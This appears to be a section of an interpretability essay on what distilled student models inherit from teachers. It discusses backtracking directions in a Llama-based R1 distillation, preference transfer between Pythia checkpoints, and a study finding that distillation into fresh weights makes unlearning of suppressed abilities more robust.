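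### Students with their own pretraining

Ward and colleagues studied backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on text generated by R1. DeepSeek had trained R1 by reinforcement learning from its own base model, while Meta had separately pretrained Llama-3.1-8B.

The student learned to backtrack from R1's solutions, and presumably would not have learned this if R1 had never changed course in them. But R1's text could not specify which of Llama's directions to use. Ward and colleagues found their backtracking direction in Llama's activations before any fine-tuning on that text, so the direction must come from Llama's own pretraining. R1 may use a feature with a similar role, but the student could not have copied that feature's direction, because the two models share no coordinate system.

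The experiment therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning reused R1's base features. Reinforcement learning changed R1, but Ward's team compared Llama with a student trained by supervised learning. Their phrase "reasoning fine-tuning" correctly describes the student's training, but the result isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. To get such evidence, researchers could look for a comparable direction in DeepSeek's base model and add it to both that model and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone. If only R1-Zero backtracked, that would be the result that the Llama experiment is sometimes taken to provide. The steering experiments by Venhoff and colleagues don't provide it either, because their vectors came from optimising the base model's output.

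The Llama result makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning could work this way. If pretraining gave one base model a direction useful for backtracking, it may have given DeepSeek's base model something similar. But supervised training on R1's text shows the student where to backtrack, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning has to produce useful backtracking itself before training can reward it. A feature may therefore be much harder to connect to a behaviour by trial and error than by imitation.

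Whether the backtracking direction is accurate also depends on which of the three answers about content is right. Suppose R1 often abandons a sound approach to geometry problems, and the student learns to do the same. The student's direction is wrong in these cases if it inherits the content "this approach is failing", but correct if it represents that R1 would change course. Under the third answer, its accuracy depends on which condition in the text made it useful for imitating R1. That condition might be something like "the writer has expressed doubt", which Llama may have represented since its pretraining. A researcher could test this possibility with passages in which a writer expresses doubt about a sound approach, or expresses none about a failing one. No such test would reveal content from R1's own training, because the student's training contained no signal from R1 except its text.

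Experiments with simple preferences also suggest that a student's own pretraining limits what it can learn from a teacher. Tang and colleagues took Pythia models from several points in pretraining, gave some of them a preference for bears, and used their probabilities to train others. Teachers taken after 2,000 steps could pass the preference on to students taken from late in pretraining. Late teachers passed almost none of it to students taken after 2,000 steps, even though the late teachers had the stronger preference. Something the student needs to respond to the teacher's signal must therefore develop between 2,000 steps and the later points. It might be a feature for bears, or a connection between such a feature and the rest of the network, but the experiments don't identify it.

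### Students trained from scratch

A student model that starts from random weights has no pretrained features, so everything it represents must develop during distillation or later training. This makes it a good test of whether a student acquires teacher features that don't affect the teacher's outputs.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes such a test. Developers sometimes try to remove an ability from a model, such as one that could help people do harm, by training the model until it no longer shows that ability. But this may only suppress the ability, as fine-tuning did with story twists. The teachers in the study were models in which an ability had been suppressed by one of three methods. Each student started from random weights and learned from one of these teachers, with the same data and number of steps as the original pretraining. The data was Korean and English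 text in one experiment and arithmetic and English text in the other.

The researchers then trained three kinds of model on the missing ability and compared how quickly each learned it. The models were the suppressed teacher, its student, and a model that had never had the ability because the researchers had filtered the relevant material out of its pretraining data. They concluded that distillation makes unlearning more robust, meaning that the ability is harder to restore in the student than in the teacher.

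This fits the view that distillation copies outputs but not features. The student and the original model trained on the same text, but the original model learned to predict the actual next token, while the student learned to match the suppressed teacher's outputs. A feature that the teacher still computes but no longer uses in its outputs doesn't affect the student's loss, so training doesn't push the student to learn it. But slower relearning is only indirect evidence, as the experiments on modular arithmetic showed. Probing the student's activations for the missing information would be a more direct test.

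A suppressed teacher is also a special case of a teacher that is systematically wrong. Suppose its features still carry the right answer to a multiplication problem, but suppression has changed its later weights so that it writes a wrong one. The student learns to write the wrong answer and may never form a feature for the right one. If it doesn't, the inheritance answer can't apply, because the student has no feature to inherit the content. A student that started from the teacher's original weights, however, would already have the features for multiplication, and learning to match the suppressed teacher might only teach it not to use them.
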